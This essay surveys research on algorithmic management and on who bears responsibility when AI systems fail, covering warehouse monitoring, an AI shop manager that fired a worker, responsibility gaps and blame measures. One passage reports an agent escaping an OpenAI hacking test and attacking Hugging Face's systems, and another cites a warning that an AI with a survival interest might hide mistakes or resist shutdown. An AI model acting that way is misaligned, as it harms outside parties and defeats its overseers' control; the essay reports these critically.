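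The average effects of monitoring on stress are smaller than the warehouse accounts might suggest. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of workers in a review of electronic monitoring. Monitoring correlated at 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction, so it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in each. Its correlation with performance was −0.01, effectively zero. This weakens the case for monitoring as a way to raise output, though an average over many kinds of job can hide large effects in some of them.

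People may also resent monitoring more when a machine does it. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek ran four experiments with about 1,200 people. In two of them, participants came up with ideas while believing that either a person or an AI was monitoring and evaluating them. Those who believed it was an AI performed worse and criticised the monitoring more. In another experiment, people imagined working in a call centre. They felt they had less autonomy under algorithmic monitoring and were more inclined to resist it, but both differences shrank when they were told the monitoring was meant to help them improve.

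Software can also change pay from one job to the next, which makes pay hard for workers to check. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 UK Uber drivers who had obtained their own data. In 2023, Uber introduced a pricing system that let the fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Average earnings then fell from over £22 an hour to just over £19, after adjusting for inflation but before costs such as fuel. Uber's typical share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. Drivers also spent more time waiting for work.

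The drivers were volunteers, and the numbers of drivers and passengers changed over the same period, so the new system may not explain the whole fall. A quiet market is less likely to explain Uber's higher share. Drivers who see only their own offers would have struggled to discover either change without pooling their records.

Some workers do value this kind of job. Kellogg and colleagues cite studies in which drivers and freelancers appreciated the flexibility, the variety or the chance to choose their own strategy for earning more. On one set of online platforms, clients at first discriminated against workers from poorer countries, but published data on the quality of those workers' past work later helped them overcome the stereotype.

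### When software assigns the work

One of the best arguments for algorithmic management is that workers may consider it fairer than a boss. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bai, Dai and colleagues tested this in a warehouse run by the Chinese company Alibaba. For 15 days, they randomly assigned half of the pickers to receive their lists of items from a machine that seemed to use an algorithm, and the other half to receive them from a person. Both groups' lists followed the same rule.

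Pickers who got their lists from the machine rated the process as much fairer, by about one standard deviation, and worked 16% to 18% more efficiently. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and the researchers found it again in a different group of warehouse workers.

Because the rule was the same, the benefit must have come from how workers felt about the source of the lists, not from better lists. A picker who gets a bad list from a person may suspect that he gave the good ones to his friends, but has no such reason to suspect a machine. That could also explain why these results differ from Schlund and Zitek's. Workers may welcome software that assigns tasks impartially and still dislike software that monitors and judges them, and many employers buy both functions in the same system.

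The impression of fairness could also wear off. A company that programs a machine to give the best lists to its fastest workers may benefit from the machine's neutral appearance for a while, until people notice who always gets the easy work. A worker in one of the workplaces discussed below had begun asking about this.

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) examined whether workers want at least some control over who does what. Participants worked with a human assistant and a robot to fetch parts and build Lego kits. In one arrangement, the participant assigned all the tasks. In another, she chose her own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned everything.

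Participants in a study by Gombolay and colleagues preferred to let the robot assign all the tasks, although the researchers had expected shared control to give the best combination of efficiency and satisfaction. The robot was also better at assigning tasks, and the team worked faster when the robot assigned some or all of them. People who assigned the tasks themselves tended to take on too much of the work when their teammate was a robot.

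The result makes sense for a short task. Scheduling is tiresome, the robot did it well, and everyone wanted to finish quickly. But participants could not lose their pay or their job if they fell behind, the experiment was too short for anyone to get the worst assignment every day for a year, and they had no reason to think the robot's schedule would hurt their backs. A warehouse worker's interests overlap much less with her employer's. The experiment shows that people do not insist on control for its own sake, but it did not test what they would accept from a system that serves an employer who wants 420 items an hour.

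### Obeying a machine

Supervision also requires people to do as they are told. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) at the University of Manitoba tested whether people would obey a robot. They asked 27 volunteers to rename computer files by hand, in batches that grew from tens to thousands. The experimenter was a man in a lab coat for some volunteers and a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person for the others. The volunteers knew they could leave at any time and keep their payment. When someone tried to stop, the experimenter urged them to go on, with phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue."

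After 80 minutes, 86% of the volunteers with the human experimenter were still obeying, compared with 46% of those with the robot. With so few volunteers, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The task was boring but not unethical, so the study is better evidence of people's willingness to waste their own time than of their willingness to hurt someone else.

In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) ran four experiments, one with money at stake, with 1,701 people in total. Participants were consistently less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than the same instruction from a human one, partly because they saw the AI as having less of a mind.

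People's lower obedience to machines in these experiments is mildly reassuring, but it may not last. If people obey supervisors who seem to have minds, an AI that talks fluently and remembers a worker's birthday could get more obedience than the machines tested here. Software can also give the same order to far more people than a human boss can. If the Manitoba rates applied to a workplace, a human boss with 12 subordinates would get about ten to obey, while a program instructing 1,000 workers would get 460 to obey.

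A picker's obedience also depends less on what she thinks of the machine than these experiments imply. She goes to the next shelf because her scanner will not show her another task until she does, and because she can lose her job if her rate is low. A worker with a human boss can argue with the boss or go to another manager, but Kellogg and colleagues point out that some platforms prevent contact with human managers, so a worker who wants to question an instruction may have nobody to ask.

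### Managers who defend decisions they did not make

Software that supervises workers also changes the work of managers. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 US workers who regularly used AI or other automated systems at work. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management-related settings, including two crew members at a large chain. Interviews lasted about 90 minutes, and participants also demonstrated the system they used.

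The doctors made the final decision and answered for it, so they wanted to know when the software was likely to be wrong. The bankers and loan officers, two of whom managed branches, had to answer for decisions they did not make. An automated system approved or rejected each loan, and they explained the result to the customer. One loan officer had two customers who were friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and rejected the other, and he could only say he was sorry.

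Lee and colleagues describe an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which bankers must explain a system's decisions but have little power to change them. They call the banker an "explainer-of-record", because customers cannot question the system and question the banker instead. Two branch managers described applicants who had gone bankrupt after a medical problem or a natural disaster. The managers' experience suggested that the system had misjudged these people, but they had few ways to add the missing information or change the result. They could be accountable, in the narrow sense of having to explain a decision, without having an explanation to give. A person in this position can become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

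Other managers kept the right to disagree but found it hard to use. A recruiting director said his team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who didn't had to justify the choice to the others. As he put it, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a manager must either follow the recommendation or choose the one alternative, and exactly one of them is right. She thinks the recommendation is right with probability *q*. If she follows it and it is wrong, she gets an amount of blame *F*. If she overrules it and it was right, she gets *D*. To keep her expected blame as low as possible, she should follow it whenever

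*q* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

If wrongly following the software and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, she follows the recommendation when she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, she follows the recommendation whenever she thinks it has more than a 20% chance of being right. She would then hire a candidate she considered 75% likely to be the wrong choice, because the software had recommended him. Her employer could reduce this pressure by asking for a short justification of every decision, including those that agree with the software.

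These managers' accounts seem to conflict with the OECD survey, in which managers said that software gave them more autonomy. The difference probably depends on who controls the tool. Software that shows managers which orders are late gives them more information, but when a bank's head office automates lending, its branch managers can no longer make those decisions themselves. Lee and colleagues cannot separate the effect of who controls the tool from the effect of the industry, because nearly everyone who had to explain the AI's decisions worked in finance. With only sixteen interviews, they also can't show how common the problem is.

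The two crew members worked under software that assigned people to shifts or stations. One said it was like having a new manager, with a person visiting once a week to check that everyone was following the system. The other said that staff followed it for a while after each complaint and then went back to their own preferences. He wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar, and whether she really was faster. To answer that, he needed to see the pattern over several weeks and the rule behind it, not just an explanation of a single day's rota.

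One worker missed talking to his managers and coworkers, which he now had much less need to do. People had used those conversations to learn the job, swap tasks and ask for exceptions. A supply chain analyst, however, complained that when one person ignored the system, it disrupted everyone else's work. They could both be right, but the software gave them no way to discuss it.

Working closely with performance data can change how managers see people. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees had helped run a picking department and tried to vary people's tasks so nobody picked all day. On busy days she forgot, and sent someone to pick for ten hours without saying hello. Amazon asks workers in its staff survey whether their manager treats them more like a number than a person.

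Managers are also supervising more people. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the average US manager now has 12 direct reports, and companies are using AI both to make this possible and to justify it. A manager who gives six reports an hour each per week would, with 12, have to work six more hours or cut each person's time to half an hour. That half-hour has to cover the corrections, exceptions and complaints that the software cannot handle. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said they needed more analytical skill because of these tools and 32% said they needed more social skill, but these skills won't help much if managers have no time to use them.

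Some companies may try to fill the gap with an AI copy of the manager. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) held six workshops in which 23 managers and workers imagined AI "clones" trained on a manager's messages and past decisions. Such a clone might attend meetings or pass on information. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, workers accepted it as an addition to contact with their manager but not as a replacement. These were reactions to imagined systems, though, and people may feel differently once they can use a clone that replies at any hour and much sooner than their manager.

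Human managers can also soften the effects of the software. Kellogg and colleagues cite a study of a digital marketing agency where managers talked with employees about the data the software recorded about them, which reduced stress and encouraged learning. A company that removes managers because it has algorithmic management may lose the people who made the software tolerable.

### AI agents that hire and fire

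Most of the systems described so far handle one part of a manager's job. In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent nearly all of it. The agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude models and manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Luna started in April with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders.

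Andon Labs also runs a café, where an agent likewise posted a barista job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). The company legally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so they have a company to complain to or sue, even though Andon Labs' founders describe these businesses as having no human decision-makers.

In August, Luna became known as the first AI manager to fire someone. Perrigo (2026) first reported the firing in TIME, in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Andon Labs said a human manager would probably have acted sooner.

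Luna seems to have had less authority than the headlines suggested. Andon Labs asked it to review the worker's attendance against the shop's policies, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people at the company then reviewed the decision and carried it out. How much authority Luna really had depends on what the guidance was. The judgement may still have been largely Luna's if Andon Labs pointed out a rule it had missed, but it was largely the company's if Andon Labs hinted that a warning was too mild.

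An employer that wants to avoid blame could use this ambiguity, telling a worker that the AI had made the decision and a court that a person had. The difference matters under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which limits automated dismissals of platform workers. A record of what the agent recommended before anyone prompted it, and of every later instruction, would help show whether the AI or a person decided.

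Other workers at the shop described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. We cannot infer how most workers would react from a handful of people in one experimental shop, and press coverage tends to favour strong opinions. But their reaction differs sharply from that of Gombolay's participants, who were happy to let a robot assign the Lego work.

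*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had also forgotten the lateness policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. The lapse seems to have delayed a dismissal, but Luna could as easily have dismissed someone because it forgot that it had allowed them to start late. Human managers forget things too, but when an agent writes the rules, applies them and keeps the only memory of exceptions, a worker has little to appeal to. The company could keep the rules and any exceptions in a document that workers can read and the agent cannot change by itself.

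## Who is responsible when the team fails?

If Luna had dismissed a worker by mistake, the worker could have complained to Andon Labs or sued it. The worker might also have asked who was responsible, in the sense of deserving blame, and the company could have replied that nobody there chose the dismissal and nobody could have predicted it. Being able to sue the company does not answer that question, because a company can owe compensation even if no person deserves blame. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether a reply like the company's could be true.

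### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that a machine could cause harm for which no one is responsible. He started from the common view that a person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the user by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles do not normally explode.

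Machines that learn upset this division. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift's average waiting time will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait, and nobody in the building told the lift to leave him there.

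Matthias summed up the general case in five premises, which fit the payments agent to different degrees.

| Premise | Does it hold for the payments agent? |
|---|---|
| Programmers lose control of the finished program and cannot check it for errors. | Yes. Nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line. |
| The machine's surroundings shape its behaviour. | Partly. The model may stay the same between updates, but what it reads affects what it does. |
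| Useful machines have to learn on the job, so they have to make mistakes. | Partly. The agent makes mistakes, but not because it is experimenting. |
| Human supervision is often impossible or too expensive. | For 400 invoices a day, perhaps. For one £40,000 payment, no. |
| Society cannot do without such machines. | Doubtful. The company could use the agent for small payments only. |

If nobody can check the program, predict its behaviour or supervise it in time, nobody has the control that blame requires. The fifth premise rules out the obvious solution of not using the machine. Matthias concluded that blaming someone anyway would be unjust, and that the alternative is a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems nobody can fairly be held responsible.

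Matthias's argument works best for single outcomes. He recognised that a manufacturer can predict how often its lifts will perform well, but dismissed this as irrelevant to responsibility because a statistic cannot rule out error. That dismissal seems too quick. A drunk driver does not know whom he will hit, but nobody excuses him for that reason. Similarly, a company that knows its agent gets 40 invoices in 1,000 wrong cannot predict which supplier will lose money, but it may still deserve blame for taking an unreasonable risk. Matthias mentioned in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers. He called this "a different point", but many of his critics consider it the main one.

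*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which an agent escaped from an OpenAI test of hacking ability through a previously unknown vulnerability. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody directed each step, but OpenAI had instructed the agent to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because the agent was still pursuing the objective it had been given. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen that the agent would attack Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI had chosen to run a test in which an escape would be dangerous.

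### Replies to Matthias

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts philosophers into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them but see little reason for concern, and those who are concerned. Tigard (2020), who belongs to the first group, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of technology. Even if nobody foresaw the £40,000 error, for instance, the auditor can demand an explanation from the company, the company can restrict the agent, and everyone can agree who will answer for the next mistake.

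This describes well how organisations recover from failures, but it does not fully answer Matthias. He could accept all these practices and still say that no individual deserves blame for the lost money. Whether that is a responsibility gap depends on how much of responsibility is a matter of deserving blame.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that people who worry about such gaps have not made clear when one occurs, and then asks why it would matter if one did. He is not convinced by the common worries that gaps would have bad consequences and that using autonomous weapons would violate the moral rules of war if nobody were responsible for the deaths.

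The payments office gives some support to Königs's view of the consequences. The company can repay the supplier, correct the matching rule and buy insurance without finding anyone to blame. Having to pay for this error also gives it a reason to prevent the next one. But the family of someone killed by a machine may want a person to admit having done wrong, and compensation will not give them that if nobody did. Königs could reply that people already live with this after storms and pure accidents. Here, though, a company chose to use the machine, often for profit, so the family has more reason to suspect that somebody was careless.

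*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some moral choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, and whoever decides has to live with that. A hospital with one intensive-care bed and two patients might spare its doctors some of this burden by letting a machine choose. This works only if the doctors aren't responsible for the choice, so the hospital would have to accept a gap. But the hospital would still have chosen the rule the machine follows, and doctors relieved of the burden could be less inclined to question that rule.

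People disagree partly because they use "responsibility gap" for several problems. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguished four. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to others what they did and why. In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain their actions to citizens. In an active responsibility gap, people do not recognise or carry out their duties before anything goes wrong. If someone in the payments office was careless about the matching rule, there might be no culpability gap, but there might still be an active responsibility gap because nobody thought it was their job to test the rule. Königs's arguments are mostly about blame, so even if he is right, the company should still make sure somebody tests it.

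### The organisation as a responsible agent

Another reply is that the company itself can be responsible. Christian List defends this in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), building on earlier work with Philip Pettit. On their account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A company can meet these conditions through its committees, records and procedures.

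List and Pettit's work on group decisions shows why a company's responsibility need not be the sum of its members' responsibility. Suppose three directors must decide whether the agent may pay invoices on its own. Company policy allows this only if the agent is accurate enough and the bank can recover mistaken payments.

| Director | Is it accurate enough? | Can the bank recover mistakes? | Should it pay alone? |
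|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the two questions and then apply the policy, the agent gets permission to pay, although two of the three directors think it should not. If £40,000 then disappears, Ana and Ben can truthfully say they opposed giving permission, and Carla had only one vote of three. The company reached the decision through its own procedure, so it makes sense to hold the company responsible and also to ask whether each director answered the questions carefully.

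Holding an organisation responsible works less well when no single one made the choice. One firm may have trained the agent's model, another built the agent and a third set the matching rule. Military ethicists have long faced a similar difficulty, which they call the problem of many hands. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. A company also has no conscience, and a fine may fall on shareholders or customers who had nothing to do with the decision.

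List thinks an AI system might itself become a responsible agent if it met the same conditions. He suggests that, in high-stakes settings, regulators allow autonomous systems only if their makers have built them to function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on the liability. But understanding moral reasons would not be enough to make punishment work, because the agent would still have no career to lose. Developers could try to give it a strong interest in its own survival, but DeBardeleben warns that it might then hide its mistakes or resist being shut down. A company that wants somebody to fear the consequences of a bad payment is therefore better off choosing a person, provided that person can do something about it.

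### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does.

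This account is based on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, from whom Matthias also took his idea of control, but its conclusion is more hopeful than his. Under its conditions, a person can control a system without predicting or approving each action. A naval gun that fires by itself, such as Goalkeeper, could meet them if it responds to the crew's reasons for switching it on and if someone in the crew understands what it may do.

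The payments office fails both tests. The company wants to pay whoever did the work, but the matching rule responds to how similar two names look. The two usually give the same answer, so nobody noticed the difference until two suppliers had similar names. The office also fails the tracing test because no one person met its condition, even though there was a person at every important step. The manager knew that people would hold her responsible but did not understand the matching rule. The people who wrote the rule understood it, but may not have known that the manager relied on it without seeing the bank accounts.

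The company could fix this by having the manager approve the matching rule after seeing the cases where it fails, or by making one of the people who wrote the rule answer for wrong matches. It could fix the tracking problem by making the agent compare account numbers as well as names.

The tracking condition is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. Warehouse software that sets a target of 420 items an hour may respond very well to the employer's reasons and badly to the worker's, such as avoiding a back injury. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to the *relevant* reasons, but someone still has to decide which reasons are relevant. They also give no simple measure of how much control is enough. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that several people may exercise control at different times. This gives people more opportunities to build their reasons into the system, but each of them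 may understand only a small part of it.

### The moral crumple zone

When nobody meets the tracing condition, people may blame whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

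One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and their later mistakes made the accident worse. Blaming only the operators would overlook the part played by the people who designed the panel.

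A company trying to be responsible can create a crumple zone if it names someone as the owner of an agent they have no power over. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, discusses a panel of 29 experts convened by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, 72% of whom agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The panel's organisers recommended naming an accountable human for every decision, but also sharing responsibility among the developers, the company and the people who defined the agent's use. The post points out that a company will find it much easier to name someone than to share responsibility properly.

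### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in a 2019 report.

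| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The system switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
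| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car begins to slow and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

The system detected the pedestrian early but did not predict her path, because it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed its classification of her. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. To keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, they had added a one-second delay before braking, during which the car relied on Vasquez, its operator.

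She had been looking down for about a third of the journey. She last looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The investigators found that her phone was streaming a television show. She later said she was only listening to it and had been checking work messages on another phone.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. At 44 miles an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard (at 7 metres per second squared) needs about 57 metres to stop, so she would have to notice the danger roughly 2.9 seconds before reaching it. The investigators also concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

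The investigators concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. They also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under ten miles an hour in the other three. The investigators listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further factors.

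In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez, who had been in the driver's seat, with negligent homicide. She was the only person prosecuted. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

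Vasquez does not fit Elish's term perfectly. She had the authority and the means to stop the car, and watching the road was most of her job. But Uber gave her a task that people do badly, took away the colleague who might have noticed her looking down, and turned off a system that would probably have saved Herzberg anyway. Vasquez could deserve some blame and still have taken blame that belonged to others, but it is impossible to say how much without knowing her proper share.

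### Calculating responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure one part of this in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They give a person whose choice contributed to an outcome a degree of responsibility of

1 / (1 + *k*),

where *k* is the least number of other changes needed before her choice alone decides the outcome. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter scores 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one supporter's vote mattered, so each supporter scores 1/6.

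Suppose two managers approve a wrong payment. If the payment needed both approvals, either manager could have stopped it by refusing. No other change was necessary, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If either approval was enough, one manager's refusal would have stopped the payment only if the other had refused too, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2. If five managers approved the payment and any one approval was enough, each would score 1/5.

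These scores don't add up to a fixed total, since two managers who each score 1 have a combined score of 2. A company that wants shares can divide each score by the total, which gives each manager half under both rules. But this hides the important difference between the rules, which is that when the payment needed both approvals, neither manager can claim that refusing would have made no difference.

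The crash in Tempe shows another limit of the measure. Vasquez scores 1 if looking up in time would have saved Herzberg, and Uber scores 1 if leaving Volvo's braking system switched on would have saved her. Herzberg also scores 1, because she would have lived if she had crossed somewhere else. Few people would say that she deserved as much blame as Uber, so the measure must capture something other than blame.

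Chockler and Halpern recognised this and defined a separate degree of blame, which is the person's average responsibility across the situations she considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each was. Suppose the payments manager knew that one clean match in 200 was wrong, and her approval alone released the payment. Her degree of blame for approving would be 0.005. Suppose the people who wrote the matching rule knew that it failed one time in ten for suppliers with names this similar, and that any such failure would lead to a wrong payment. Their degree of blame for leaving it in place would be 0.1, 20 times hers. The calculation can also use what someone *should* have believed. If the company had warned the manager about similar names, she could not reduce her blame by ignoring the warning.

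### How much does the person add?

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer measure something else: how much of what happens comes from the person and how much from the machine. Their *Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation* (2020) uses information theory. If a machine gives recommendations *Y* and a person makes decisions *X*, her responsibility is

*H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*).

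*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about her decisions, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's recommendations. For a choice between two options with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is greatest, at one bit, when both options are equally likely, and zero when one of them is certain.

Suppose the agent recommends paying half of all disputed invoices and holding the other half, and the manager is as likely to follow a recommendation to pay as a recommendation to hold. Her decisions then have an overall uncertainty of one bit, and her responsibility depends on how often she follows the agent.

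| How often she follows the agent | Her responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

If she follows every recommendation, anyone who has seen the agent's list already knows what she will do, so she adds nothing to it. Her score falls slowly at first because occasional disagreements are informative, and she still scores almost half when she overrules the agent one time in ten.

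Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments, published in 2021. People classified items with help from systems of differing accuracy. The researchers predicted each person's responsibility from the abilities of the person and the system, then compared the prediction with how much the person contributed and how responsible the person felt. The predictions correlated strongly with both. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on the system less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was best for the result.

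Douer and Meyer concluded that a person put in charge of a much more capable machine does not necessarily make a meaningful contribution. She may have formal authority without real authority. Companies could use the measure to look for such cases in their own records.

Anyone using the score would have to interpret it carefully. A manager who examines every invoice and agrees with the agent because it is right scores as low as one who approves without looking, while a manager who decides by tossing a coin scores 1. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot settle who was responsible for the £40,000 payment that went to the wrong supplier.

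A more serious problem is that a person can lower her score by neglecting her job. If the manager stops checking and accepts everything, her measured responsibility falls to zero, even though she may deserve blame for doing so. The company can also lower her score by giving her only four seconds for each invoice. The score would be the same whether the manager neglected her duty or the company made it impossible to carry out.

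Both measures leave out such duties, as well as people's intentions, the pressure on them and whether they had a fair chance to act, so someone has to supply those facts separately. The measures are most useful for checking claims about influence. If a company blames its manager for a year of bad payments, but her decisions added almost nothing to the agent's, the company should explain why she had so little effect.

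### Whom people blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people assign responsibility when it is unclear which member of a team caused a failure. The 1,801 participants read about a bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications. The team was either two people or one person and an AI system. Participants then divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 assigned all of it to one particular human member. Participants either imagined being that person or read about another employee in that role.

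| The team's mistake | Whose responsibility | Beside a person | Beside an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | Participant | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified financial records | Employee | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Wrong file numbers | Employee | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loans too large to repay | Participant | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discriminatory lending | Employee | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Discriminatory lending | Participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |

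People assigned the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI. The effect was about as large for a clerical error as for falsified records, and it appeared even when people were judging themselves. The 14-point figure may be 13, because the paper gives two averages for the falsified records, and the lower one, used in the table, fits its other calculations better.

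Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People thought the AI was less free to choose than a human colleague, so they held the AI's partner more responsible. In the experiment that measured perceived autonomy, it statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. They also tested whether people blamed the AI less because it seemed to have less of a mind, or blamed themselves more because AI threatened their sense of worth. Neither explained the effect. But they measured perceived autonomy without changing it, so something else could have influenced both how autonomous people thought the AI was and how they assigned responsibility.

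They also describe an equal split as the proper response, since participants had no information about who caused the mistake. That is debatable, because someone who believes that an AI cannot be morally responsible at all has a good reason to put more than half of the blame on the person. The scale offered no way to blame the bank, the manager who designed the process or the firm that built the AI, so people may have chosen the colleague because the only other option was a program. The study also used imaginary cases from one industry, and nobody faced real consequences.

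This effect is the opposite of what Wiles and colleagues found. In their study, managers whose organisations listed AI agents on their organisational charts took less responsibility for work by an "AI employee" than for work by an AI tool. Nyilasy and colleagues made a different comparison, between an AI and a person, but the managers' answers about a human employee suggest that the findings do conflict. These managers assigned themselves about 57% of the accountability when they thought a person had drafted the documents and about 42% when they thought an AI employee had, though these groups were small.

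Perceived autonomy could explain both results. The bank's AI had no name and no history, so people may have pictured a program carrying out its instructions. The managers read about ALEX-3 as an established member of their team, and those whose employers already list agents beside staff may have seen it as an independent worker.

Earlier research on robots supports this explanation. Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan asked 164 people to assign blame for workplace accidents involving a person and a robot. NC State's press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, reports that people usually blamed the robot if it was autonomous. But according to the study's abstract, people blamed autonomous robots almost as much as humans, and blamed other robots little more than the surroundings. In both accounts, describing a robot as autonomous shifted blame onto it.

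The choice of answers might also matter, because the managers could assign accountability to their team and their organisation's leaders as well as to themselves and the AI. They were also rating work they had just reviewed, before anyone told them that it had caused harm. A better experiment would describe the same AI to some people as bound by fixed rules and to others as free to decide, and let everyone blame the organisation too. Nyilasy and colleagues think their effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority or if strict procedures limited the person.

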